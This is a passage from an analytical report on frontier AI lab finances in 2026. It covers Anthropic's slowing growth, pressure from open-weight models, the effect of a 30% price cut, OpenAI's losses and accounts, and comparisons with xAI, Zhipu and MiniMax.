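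Mowshowitz blames most of the slowdown on weak models. He writes that customers disliked three Opus versions in a row (4.7, 4.8 and 5), that Fable had "data retention issues" and that OpenAI's Astra was impressive.

Mowshowitz also mentions claims that customers use less AI in the third quarter, which includes the summer holidays. Anthropic's short history offers little support for this, since its revenue grew by 76% in the third quarter of 2025 and by only 48% in the fourth. Damodaran's explanations are a shortage of compute, which implies too much demand, and the move to open models, which implies too little.

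Sacra estimates that Anthropic's run-rate revenue rose from $65 billion in July to $80 billion at the end of October, or about 7% a month. At that pace, fourth-quarter revenue would be about $20.7 billion, up 22% from the third quarter. So growth hadn't picked up by October, though customers couldn't yet buy Fable 5.2. Growth of 22% would still be well above the 9% a quarter that Anthropic needs to cover its compute contracts through 2030.

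Forecasts of next year's revenue vary widely depending on how much weight the third quarter gets. Cape Fear Advisors calculate that revenue would be about $82 billion if the third-quarter slowdown continued. They also measured eight growth rates from the filing, which all give $193 billion or more. They conclude that six quarters of history aren't enough to tell which forecast is right.

### Complaints about AI bills

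Businesses were complaining about the cost of AI before growth slowed. In June, Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* quoted OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who called corporate concern over costs "the most fair criticism of AI so far". In a survey of nearly 1,000 companies by the consulting firm Bain, 40% reported that AI had cut their costs by less than 10%. One technology executive called the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models "existential".

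Axios also repeats a consultant's story about a client that accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in one month. That would have been about an eighth of Anthropic's average monthly revenue in the second quarter. The story could be true, but it is second-hand and the company is unnamed, so it would be unwise to rely on it.

Customers' complaints show that they have a motive to spend less, but the complaints coincided with the fastest growth in Anthropic's 2026 accounts. Forrester reports that some organisations have pulled back because of usage costs. In October, the investor Evangelos Simoudis told Lorica that there was "a big movement afoot to decrease costs" among large companies. Simoudis said they first try smaller proprietary models, and some are also starting to experiment with open-weight ones. Simoudis didn't think open models had yet had their full effect, since the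 October filing's detailed accounts ended in June.

Anthropic can keep some of this business by selling Sonnet to customers who find Opus too expensive, but it loses the business of those who switch to an open model, which they can run themselves or rent from any company that hosts it.

### How close the cheaper models come

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how long open-weight models take to catch up with proprietary ones. Raschka counted the days between each open-weight model's release and that of the first publicly available proprietary model to score at least as high on an index of AI capability. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro came out on 4 November, 64 days after Claude Fable 5.1 had reached its level. It was still the best open-weight model on 3 December, so the lag had grown to 93 days. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days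 behind.

Open models' lag behind the leading labs at release shows no steady trend. The lag was 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and 95 for Kimi K3 in July 2026. Open models have kept pace with the leading labs for more than two years without overtaking them. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 five days after Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Fable 5.1.

A single index also doesn't show how far open models lag on different tasks. In cybersecurity, they are six to seven months behind, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. They are closer in the work that matters most to Anthropic's sales. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge that two Chinese models, Kimi K3 and GLM 5.3, can do many of the coding tasks behind Anthropic's growth. Cloutier and colleagues work at SemiAnalysis, whose earlier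 estimates of Anthropic's margins were very favourable, but they accept that an open model that was cheap and capable enough would be disastrous for the labs' margins.

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the best open model three points behind the closed leader on another index, at 60% of the price. It suggests that either kind of model will do for tasks that would take a person less than eight hours, and that customers still need the leader for longer tasks, which open models reach about four months later. Mozilla campaigns for open software, but its estimate of the lag is close to the other estimates.

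Some of the cheapest competition comes from large companies that earn their money from other businesses. *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36...* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reports that Ember costs about a fiftieth as much per task as Meta's larger Muse Wonder. Cost per task is a better guide than price per token because some models need many more tokens for the same job. Wonder scored 44 on the same index and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65, so Ember is no substitute for Fable on difficult work, but a business that uses AI to sort customer emails may not need anything better. Rolfes expects similar pressure from Nvidia, and told Lauricella that the company can offer open models cheaply because its main aim is to sell chips.

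According to Lorica, however, large companies are still reluctant to use Chinese models. They may become less reluctant because American hosts such as Fireworks now run Kimi K3 on servers in the United States and promise not to keep customers' data.

*Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts* (Azhar, 2026) describes new models as the key to Anthropic's growth. Models under six months old brought in 80% of revenue, but if open models take about three months to catch up, some of that revenue came from Claude models that an open model had already matched. A figure for models less than three months old would show how much revenue depends on being ahead of open models, but Anthropic hasn't published one.

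### Whether models are a commodity

DeLong's "Airline Scenario" is a form of the commodity argument, in which sellers of equally good models undercut each other until the price barely covers the cost of running the model and leaves nothing to pay for training. Kedrosky expects the premium for the latest models to "decline sharply" as models become more alike.

In *The moat is moot*, a post on a personal blog, Nicolas (2026) accepts this for any one model but not for the labs. Nicolas writes that the price of a given level of capability falls about tenfold a year, but that customers keep paying extra for whichever model is ahead. By the time an open model catches up, the lab has released another. Nicolas puts the median gap between major releases at Anthropic and OpenAI at eight weeks, about half the time open models need to catch up.

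Nicolas's main evidence comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers buy access to many different models:

| Paid use on OpenRouter | January 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Average price of a million tokens, closed models | $1.21 | $0.52 |
| Average price of a million tokens, open models | $0.28 | $0.084 |
| Closed price as a multiple of the open price | 4.3 | 6.2 |
| Difference in price | $0.93 | $0.44 |
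| Closed models' share of tokens | 68% | 30% |
| Closed models' share of spending | about 90% | 72% |

(The differences and January's share of spending are calculated from the other rows.)

Nicolas emphasises the third row, which shows that customers paid 4.3 times as much for closed models as for open ones in January and 6.2 times as much in October. That is hard to explain if they regard the two as interchangeable. The other rows are less favourable to the labs, because the premium halved in dollars and closed models lost nearly a fifth of the spending share to open ones. The multiple could also have risen because developers moved easy work to open models and kept closed ones only for hard work. That would be good evidence that a premium market exists, but also that it is becoming a smaller share of the total.

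OpenRouter's data probably overstates how readily most customers switch, since its users chose a service designed for switching. According to a figure Nicolas also cites, Anthropic and OpenAI together took 86% of corporate spending on AI, up from 67% a year earlier. Large companies have to test a new model, approve its security and retrain staff, so they switch more slowly than a developer who can change one line of code.

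The reply to the commodity argument is stronger for frontier labs as a group than for Anthropic alone. If buyers pay for whoever is ahead, they will pay OpenAI when OpenAI is ahead, and Mowshowitz says this is roughly what happened in the third quarter. According to Sacra, companies often use both labs and move work between them after each release. OpenAI has also been cutting its prices aggressively. Two labs with equally good models can drive the premium down even if every open model is three months behind.

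### What a 30% price cut would do

The damage from a price war depends on how much it costs to serve customers. Anthropic's income statement has one line for all compute, but a note to the accounts lists the cost of revenue, which is the direct cost of what it sells. In the first nine months of 2026, this was $4.8 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion, a gross margin of about 85%. Nicolas also cites an analyst who adds the cloud partners' cut and the compute for free users to that cost, which lowers the margin to about 65%.

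Kahn puts the cost of revenue at $2.4 billion for the first half, which leaves about $2.4 billion for the third quarter. The gross margin was therefore about 86% in that quarter, slightly higher than before, despite the price cuts and the expensive short-term compute. Anthropic must have used most of the short-term compute for research, or at least recorded it as a research expense.

Suppose Anthropic cuts all its prices by 30%. For every $100 of sales at the old prices:

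| | Cost of $15 | Cost of $35 |
|---|---|---|
| Gross margin before the cut | 85% | 65% |
| Revenue after the cut, with the same use | $70 | $70 |
| Gross profit after the cut | $55 | $35 |
| Gross margin after the cut | 79% | 50% |
| Extra use needed to restore gross profit | 55% | 86% |
| Extra use needed if serving costs also fall by 30% | 43% | 43% |

In the first column, the gross margin falls only from 85% to 79%, but gross profit per unit of use falls by more than a third, from $85 to $55. Customers would have to use 1.55 times as much (85/55) for the lab to earn the same gross profit. A lab in a price war can therefore report a high gross margin while earning much less money to spend on training.

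The 86% in the second column is probably too high for Anthropic. It was calculated as if all $35 of cost rose with paid use, but the cost of serving free users doesn't, and the cloud partners' cut shrinks when the price falls. With both adjustments, customers would need to use about 56% more. Serving costs matter more than either adjustment. Rolfes estimated before the filing that Anthropic's gross margin was 44%, and at that margin customers would have to use more than three times as much to make up for the same price cut.

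If use hadn't risen, a 30% price cut would have reduced third-quarter revenue by $5.1 billion. Anthropic would have paid its partners less, but its $1.4 billion operating profit before the donation charge would still have become a loss of more than $3 billion.

Use has risen quickly after earlier price cuts. Anthropic cut the price of Opus by two thirds in November 2025, and revenue more than doubled in the following quarter, though its models also improved. The third quarter of 2026 is a weaker test, because the $600 million decrease amounts to an average price cut of only 3.4%.

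Anthropic could supply the extra compute without serious difficulty, but finding the extra demand would be harder. Serving customers took only about a quarter of its third-quarter compute spending, so 55% more use would need roughly another 13% of total compute spending, which Anthropic could move from research. If use grew by about 50% a quarter, as revenue did in the third quarter before price cuts, Anthropic would make up the lost gross profit in just over one quarter. At 22% growth a quarter, it would take a little over two quarters.

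A rival could cut prices again in the meantime, and each further cut does more damage than the last. After two cuts of 30%, usage that originally brought in $100 brings in $49. If serving that usage costs $15, $34 is left, and customers would have to use 2.5 times as much as at the start for the lab to earn as much after serving costs as it did before the cuts. If serving it costs $35, $14 is left, and they would have to use 4.6 times as much. Both figures assume that serving costs rise in proportion to use. Cheaper chips and more efficient models would reduce the damage, but rivals can buy the chips too.

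## How OpenAI and other labs compare

OpenAI, Anthropic's closest rival, is doing much worse. It sells a similar product and needs the same kind of compute, but it lost about $13.5 billion in the third quarter of 2026, more than all of Anthropic's operating losses since its founding. In June, Rolfes pointed out that if one lab disclosed a healthy margin and the other a poor one, investors could treat the healthier lab as either the standard or the exception.

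The two companies looked much more alike a year earlier:

| Operating loss per dollar of revenue | 2024 | 2025 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $2.37 | $1.60 | $1.35 |
| Anthropic | $7.70 | $1.76 | $0.03 |

OpenAI lost slightly less than Anthropic relative to sales in 2025. From those figures alone, one would probably not have predicted that Anthropic would come close to breaking even in 2026 while OpenAI would not.

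### OpenAI's 2025 accounts

OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025 leaked in June 2026. Zitron published the main figures in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, and the Financial Times independently verified them.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Share of 2025 revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $3.70 billion | $13.07 billion | |
| Cost of revenue | $2.65 billion | $7.50 billion | 57% |
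| Research and development | $7.81 billion | $19.18 billion | 147% |
| Sales and marketing | $1.11 billion | $5.73 billion | 44% |
| General and administrative | $0.91 billion | $1.57 billion | 12% |
| Operating loss | $8.78 billion | $20.92 billion | 160% |

Garfinkle (2026), in *OpenAI’s balance sheet remains the most mysterious—and consequential—in business*, found it hard to know what to think of the leak. One difficulty is that the accounts contain three different losses. The operating loss was $20.92 billion, 2.4 times the 2024 figure. The net loss was $60.35 billion, mainly because OpenAI revalued convertible interests and warrants by $41.55 billion in the year it became a for-profit company. The same kind of non-cash charge inflated Anthropic's net loss. The part of the net loss attributed to OpenAI itself was $38.53 billion, and the "nearly 8X" in Zitron's headline compares this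 with $5.09 billion in 2024.

Zitron describes the step from $60.35 billion to $38.53 billion as removing costs and says its meaning is unclear. Line items of this kind normally assign part of a loss to outside owners of a subsidiary. If this one does, OpenAI still incurred all of the costs, and other investors bore some of the loss. The operating loss is the same either way.

About half of OpenAI's spending, $17.2 billion, went to Microsoft, one of its largest shareholders. This included $10.59 billion for research and development and $6.05 billion for cost of revenue. According to Cape Fear Advisors' *OpenAI, adding it up*, those payments made up 55% of OpenAI's research budget and 81% of its cost of revenue. The research payments alone exceeded the $7.33 billion that Anthropic spent on all its compute and infrastructure that year. Microsoft and SoftBank, another large investor, supplied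 about 9% of OpenAI's revenue, much less than OpenAI paid Microsoft.

In 2025 OpenAI would have lost money even if it had done no research. It had $5.57 billion left after the cost of revenue, but sales, marketing and administration cost $7.30 billion, leaving a loss of $1.7 billion before its $19.18 billion research budget. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told a conference on 8 December 2026 that the company runs "a very simple business" that buys or builds compute and resells it at a positive margin (Lichtenberg, 2026, *OpenAI's 'leader in waiting' Greg Brockman on going public*). The 2025 accounts do show a positive margin, of 43%, but a lab also has to pay for research, sales, marketing and administration out of it.

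The accounts also provide a check on the estimate that GPT-5's gross profit was only 0.4 times its development cost. Epoch AI's researchers assumed a gross profit of $2 billion on $6 billion of revenue. At OpenAI's actual 2025 gross margin, the profit would have been about $2.6 billion, or 0.5 times the estimated $5 billion development cost. But OpenAI may have booked some of the compute for free users outside cost of revenue, in which case the original estimate is closer to the truth.

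### The 2026 results on one measure

The 2026 figures are unaudited. OpenAI gave them to investors, and reporters later obtained them. The first quarter in this table comes from PitchBook (2026). The other two come from documents seen by The Wall Street Journal, as reported by Dina (2026) in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*.

| OpenAI | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
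|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $5.7 billion | $6.7 billion | $10.0 billion |
| Adjusted operating loss | about $7.0 billion | $10.1 billion | $10.9 billion |
| Adjusted operating margin | −122% | −150% | −109% |

In the third quarter, OpenAI's revenue grew by almost 50%, about as fast as Anthropic's. OpenAI's margin improved by 41 percentage points, but its loss grew because adjusted costs rose by $4.1 billion while revenue rose by $3.3 billion. That is about $1.24 in added costs for each additional dollar of revenue, compared with about 94 cents at Anthropic in the same quarter. Zitron's claim that costs rise at least as fast as revenue therefore still fits OpenAI but no longer fits Anthropic.

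OpenAI's adjusted figure leaves out pay in shares, which cost $2.6 billion in the third quarter, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026). Adding it back gives $13.5 billion, the operating loss that the Financial Times reported. So pay in shares explains the whole difference between OpenAI's two figures, and both can be set beside Anthropic's:

| Third quarter of 2026 | OpenAI | Anthropic |
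|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $10.0 billion | $16.96 billion |
| Adjusted operating result | −$10.9 billion (−109%) | about +$2.5 billion (15%) |
| Pay in shares | $2.6 billion | about $1.1 billion |
| Operating result | −$13.5 billion (−135%) | −$0.57 billion (−3%) |
| Operating result without Anthropic's donation charge | −$13.5 billion (−135%) | about +$1.4 billion (8%) |

The last row is the fairest comparison if OpenAI had no unusual charge of its own. The two results in that row are about $15 billion apart.

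OpenAI counts only its own share of some partner sales that Anthropic would count in full, which makes OpenAI look smaller. Axios reported in October that a widely quoted $70 billion figure for OpenAI's run-rate revenue counted partner sales in full, while the company's own method gave $50 billion. If the same ratio held throughout the third quarter, OpenAI's revenue under Anthropic's method would have been about $14 billion. The accounting difference could therefore explain much of the gap in sales between the two companies. It explains none of the gap in profit, because OpenAI's loss would still have been $13.5 billion, or 96% of revenue instead of 135%.

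These reports don't divide OpenAI's 2026 costs between serving customers and training, so they can't be used to compare the two labs' gross margins for 2026 or how much compute each uses per dollar of revenue. Comparing Anthropic's 85% gross margin for the first nine months of 2026 with OpenAI's 43% for 2025 would be misleading, because the cost of an answer fell so much in between.

### Why OpenAI loses so much more

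In the third quarter, Anthropic took in about $7 billion more than OpenAI and, excluding the donation charge, spent about $8 billion less. Both differences contributed to the gap between their results.

The most visible difference between OpenAI and other labs is its free users. ChatGPT has 1.2 billion weekly users, of whom only a little over 100 million pay, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元* (2026). The rest use compute and bring in almost nothing except some advertising revenue. But they explain less of OpenAI's loss than their number suggests. If they used half of its inference compute, the top of Epoch AI's estimate, they accounted for at most $3.75 billion of the 2025 cost of revenue, or 18% of that year's operating loss. Even if the whole sales and marketing budget also went on free users, they would account for less than half of the loss.

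Advertising could eventually cover much of that cost. Brockman puts run-rate ad revenue at $2–3 billion, up from nothing at the start of 2026. The $3 billion figure is 365 times the $8.2 million that advertisers spent on the Monday after Thanksgiving. Advertisers spend unusually heavily on that day, and OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, warned that it would take a while for that to become the normal rate.

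OpenAI's paying customers also differ from Anthropic's. Roughly half of OpenAI's revenue comes from consumers, who pay an average of about $17 a month if they account for all 100 million paying users. Their fees are fixed, so OpenAI earns no more when they use more compute, whereas most of Anthropic's revenue rises with usage.

Customer mix doesn't seem to be the main cause, however. OpenAI's run-rate revenue from businesses doubled during the third quarter, and business customers now account for about half of its sales or slightly more. If selling to businesses were enough to make a lab profitable, OpenAI's adjusted loss should have shrunk, but it grew by $800 million. Part of the reason may be that OpenAI won these customers with what The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) calls "aggressive price cuts", which increase usage faster than revenue.

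Research spending was the largest difference in 2025. OpenAI spent $19.18 billion on research, one and a half times everything Anthropic spent that year, including staff, sales and serving customers. OpenAI also works on a wider range of products. *OpenAI 今年现金消耗预计达 450 亿美元* (杨, 2026) reports that it is developing its own AI chip, code-named Jalapeno, and a consumer device. Neither is necessary for running a frontier lab, and a company that wanted a profit soon could drop both. Model research would be harder to drop, because OpenAI has to match whatever Anthropic and Google release.

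OpenAI could still follow Anthropic into profit, but later. Anthropic went from heavy losses in 2025 to an operating profit in the second quarter of 2026 by more than doubling its revenue two quarters in a row. OpenAI's revenue has recently stopped growing. Its run rate was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier and 20% below its internal target, according to *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026).

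The run rate is a loose measure. *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) reports that OpenAI combines income from current subscriptions with a projection of the coming year's usage based on recent use. Still, the $50 billion figure looks realistic, because it works out to $12.5 billion a quarter, close to the nearly $13 billion that OpenAI expects for the fourth quarter.

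### OpenAI's plans for a listing and a profit

OpenAI submitted its own confidential draft prospectus on 8 June, a week after Anthropic, and planned to list in the autumn. It then postponed the listing, citing public concern about the risks of AI. Some investors attributed the delay to doubts about how to value a company that keeps losing money (鲍, 2026, *OpenAI预计2030年前累计烧钱逾2780亿美元，同期营收目标达3500亿*). In November, Brockman said OpenAI would be ready to list in 2027 (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*). On 8 December he called 2027 the most likely year.

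A profit is further off for OpenAI, which expects to burn $45 billion of cash in 2026 and $40 billion in 2027, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026). Most reports led with the 2026 figure, which is 80% above the $25 billion OpenAI forecast in February, but the two-year total has hardly changed. In June, Cape Fear Advisors cited projections of $25–27 billion for 2026 and $57–63 billion for 2027, a total of $82–90 billion, compared with $85 billion in the new forecasts. OpenAI seems to be spending sooner than it planned, but whether it is also spending more won't be clear until 2027.

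That depends on revenue tripling to about $105 billion in 2027, a forecast reported in *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (Dina, 2026). Starting from $13 billion in the fourth quarter of 2026, OpenAI's revenue would need to grow by about 30% in each quarter of 2027. It grew by almost 50% in the third quarter of 2026 and hardly at all in the next two months, so the forecast is possible but optimistic.

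In a July presentation, OpenAI forecast revenue of $350 billion in 2030 and about $840 billion in total from 2026 to 2030. Over roughly the same period, it planned to spend $856 billion on compute and infrastructure, up from the $600 billion it had given investors in February, according to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*. That spending would slightly exceed its total revenue. By comparison, Anthropic spent 58 cents per dollar of revenue on compute in its expensive third quarter.

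The same presentation put OpenAI's total cash burn for the five years at $278 billion, down from $305 billion in a May forecast. If that total still holds, subtracting $85 billion for 2026 and 2027 leaves $193 billion for the following three years, or about $64 billion a year. OpenAI would then burn cash faster after 2027 than before, and would be very unlikely to support itself before the end of the decade.

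OpenAI's payments to Microsoft should shrink before then. OpenAI owes Microsoft roughly a fifth of its revenue, but PitchBook reports that the payments are now capped at $38 billion. At a rate of 20%, OpenAI would reach the cap after $190 billion of sales. If the cap counts payments from the start of 2026 and OpenAI meets its forecasts, it would reach the cap during 2028 and then keep up to 20 cents more of each dollar of revenue. That would help a good deal, but OpenAI's operating margin is −135%, so it needs a much larger improvement to turn a profit.

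A person familiar with OpenAI's finances told Forlini that the company has $130 billion on its balance sheet, enough for about three years of spending at the forecast rate. But raising more is getting harder. OpenAI has been trying to complete a $20 billion funding round at a $1.25 trillion valuation and has given investors extra time. It also has no rating from the major credit agencies, which makes borrowing expensive.

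### Labs inside larger companies

Google DeepMind and Meta also train frontier or near-frontier models, but outsiders can't calculate whether those models are profitable. Alphabet, Google's parent, reports revenue from Gemini subscriptions under consumer services and revenue from Gemini's business customers under cloud, but it records much of the cost of developing general AI models centrally. Meta reports most of its AI work together with Facebook and Instagram, which make their money from advertising.

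Even with full access to the books, whether an AI unit is profitable would depend on how its parent company divides revenue and costs. Suppose a search company's AI unit sells $5 billion of subscriptions and uses computers that cost $8 billion to run. Its AI answers also make the search engine more popular, which adds $6 billion of advertising revenue. The unit loses $3 billion if the company credits that advertising revenue to search, but makes $3 billion if the company credits it to AI.

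| How the company keeps its books | Result of the AI unit |
|---|---|
| Computers at cost, no credit for advertising | loss of $3 billion |
| Computers at cost, full credit for advertising | profit of $3 billion |
| Computers at a market rent of $12 billion, no credit for advertising | loss of $7 billion |

The company as a whole earns the same amount in all three cases. OpenAI and Anthropic have no such choice, because they buy most of their compute from outside suppliers and have no search engine that could share credit for the revenue. The sceptics point out that a parent company may also accept a loss on AI to protect its main business, so its results would be weak evidence of whether an independent lab can make a profit.

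xAI, which develops the Grok models, became part of SpaceX in February 2026, and SpaceX has filed public accounts since its listing in June. SpaceX's prospectus names the two clusters of AI computers in which Anthropic rents capacity, Colossus and Colossus II. According to Cape Fear Advisors, the regulator asked SpaceX in a letter of 29 May whether it had considered filing the rental contract itself.

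The rent of $1.25 billion a month comes to $15 billion a year. Rolfes estimated xAI's own run-rate revenue at $3.2 billion in June. If the two were combined, more than four fifths of the AI business's revenue would come from renting computers to a rival lab, and the business could report a large profit even if Grok lost money on every answer. To judge xAI as a frontier lab, an investor would need to see Grok's sales separately, along with the cost of the computers that SpaceX keeps for training and running Grok.

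SpaceX chose to rent those computers to Anthropic instead of using them for its own models. It presumably expected Anthropic's payments to be worth more than what Grok could have earned with the same machines, at least for now.

### The listed Chinese labs

Zhipu, which develops the GLM models, and MiniMax, which makes chatbots and video tools, both listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Unlike DeepMind, they are independent companies with accounts of their own, and unlike OpenAI, they publish them. Their prospectuses cover 2024 in full, which allows a comparison of four labs in the same year:

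| 2024 | Revenue | Loss | Loss per unit of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $3.7 billion | $8.78 billion | 2.4 |
| Anthropic | $386 million | $2.98 billion | 7.7 |
| Zhipu | 312 million yuan (about $43 million) | 2.47 billion yuan | 7.9 |
| MiniMax | $30.5 million | $244 million | 8.0 |

(The losses of the two American labs are operating losses. Those of the Chinese labs are adjusted net losses, which leave out pay in shares and the revaluation of investors' shares, so they look somewhat better than they would on the American measure.)

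Anthropic, Zhipu and MiniMax lost nearly the same amount relative to sales, although they had very different customers. Zhipu earned most of its revenue by installing models on the computers of Chinese businesses and public bodies, and MiniMax earned most of its from consumer apps, largely outside China. All three spent many times their revenue on research, with Zhipu and MiniMax spending six to seven times theirs. This fits the evidence from OpenAI that research spending affects losses more than the type of customer does, at least while a lab is small.

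In the first nine months of 2025, MiniMax's adjusted loss fell to about 3.5 times revenue, on sales of $53 million, while Zhipu's rose to about 9.2 times revenue in the first half, on sales of 191 million yuan. These figures predate the surge in demand that made Anthropic profitable in the spring of 2026, so they don't show how either company has done since.

Both are also a poor test of whether a frontier lab can make money. Their annual sales in 2024 were smaller than what Anthropic now takes in on an average day, and their best models trail the American leaders by some months. They also release many models as open weights, so other companies can sell access to them without paying for the research. A profit under those conditions would be strong evidence that AI models can pay for themselves, but a loss is weaker evidence that they can't, because a frontier lab can charge for being ahead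 and doesn't have to compete with other sellers of its own model.
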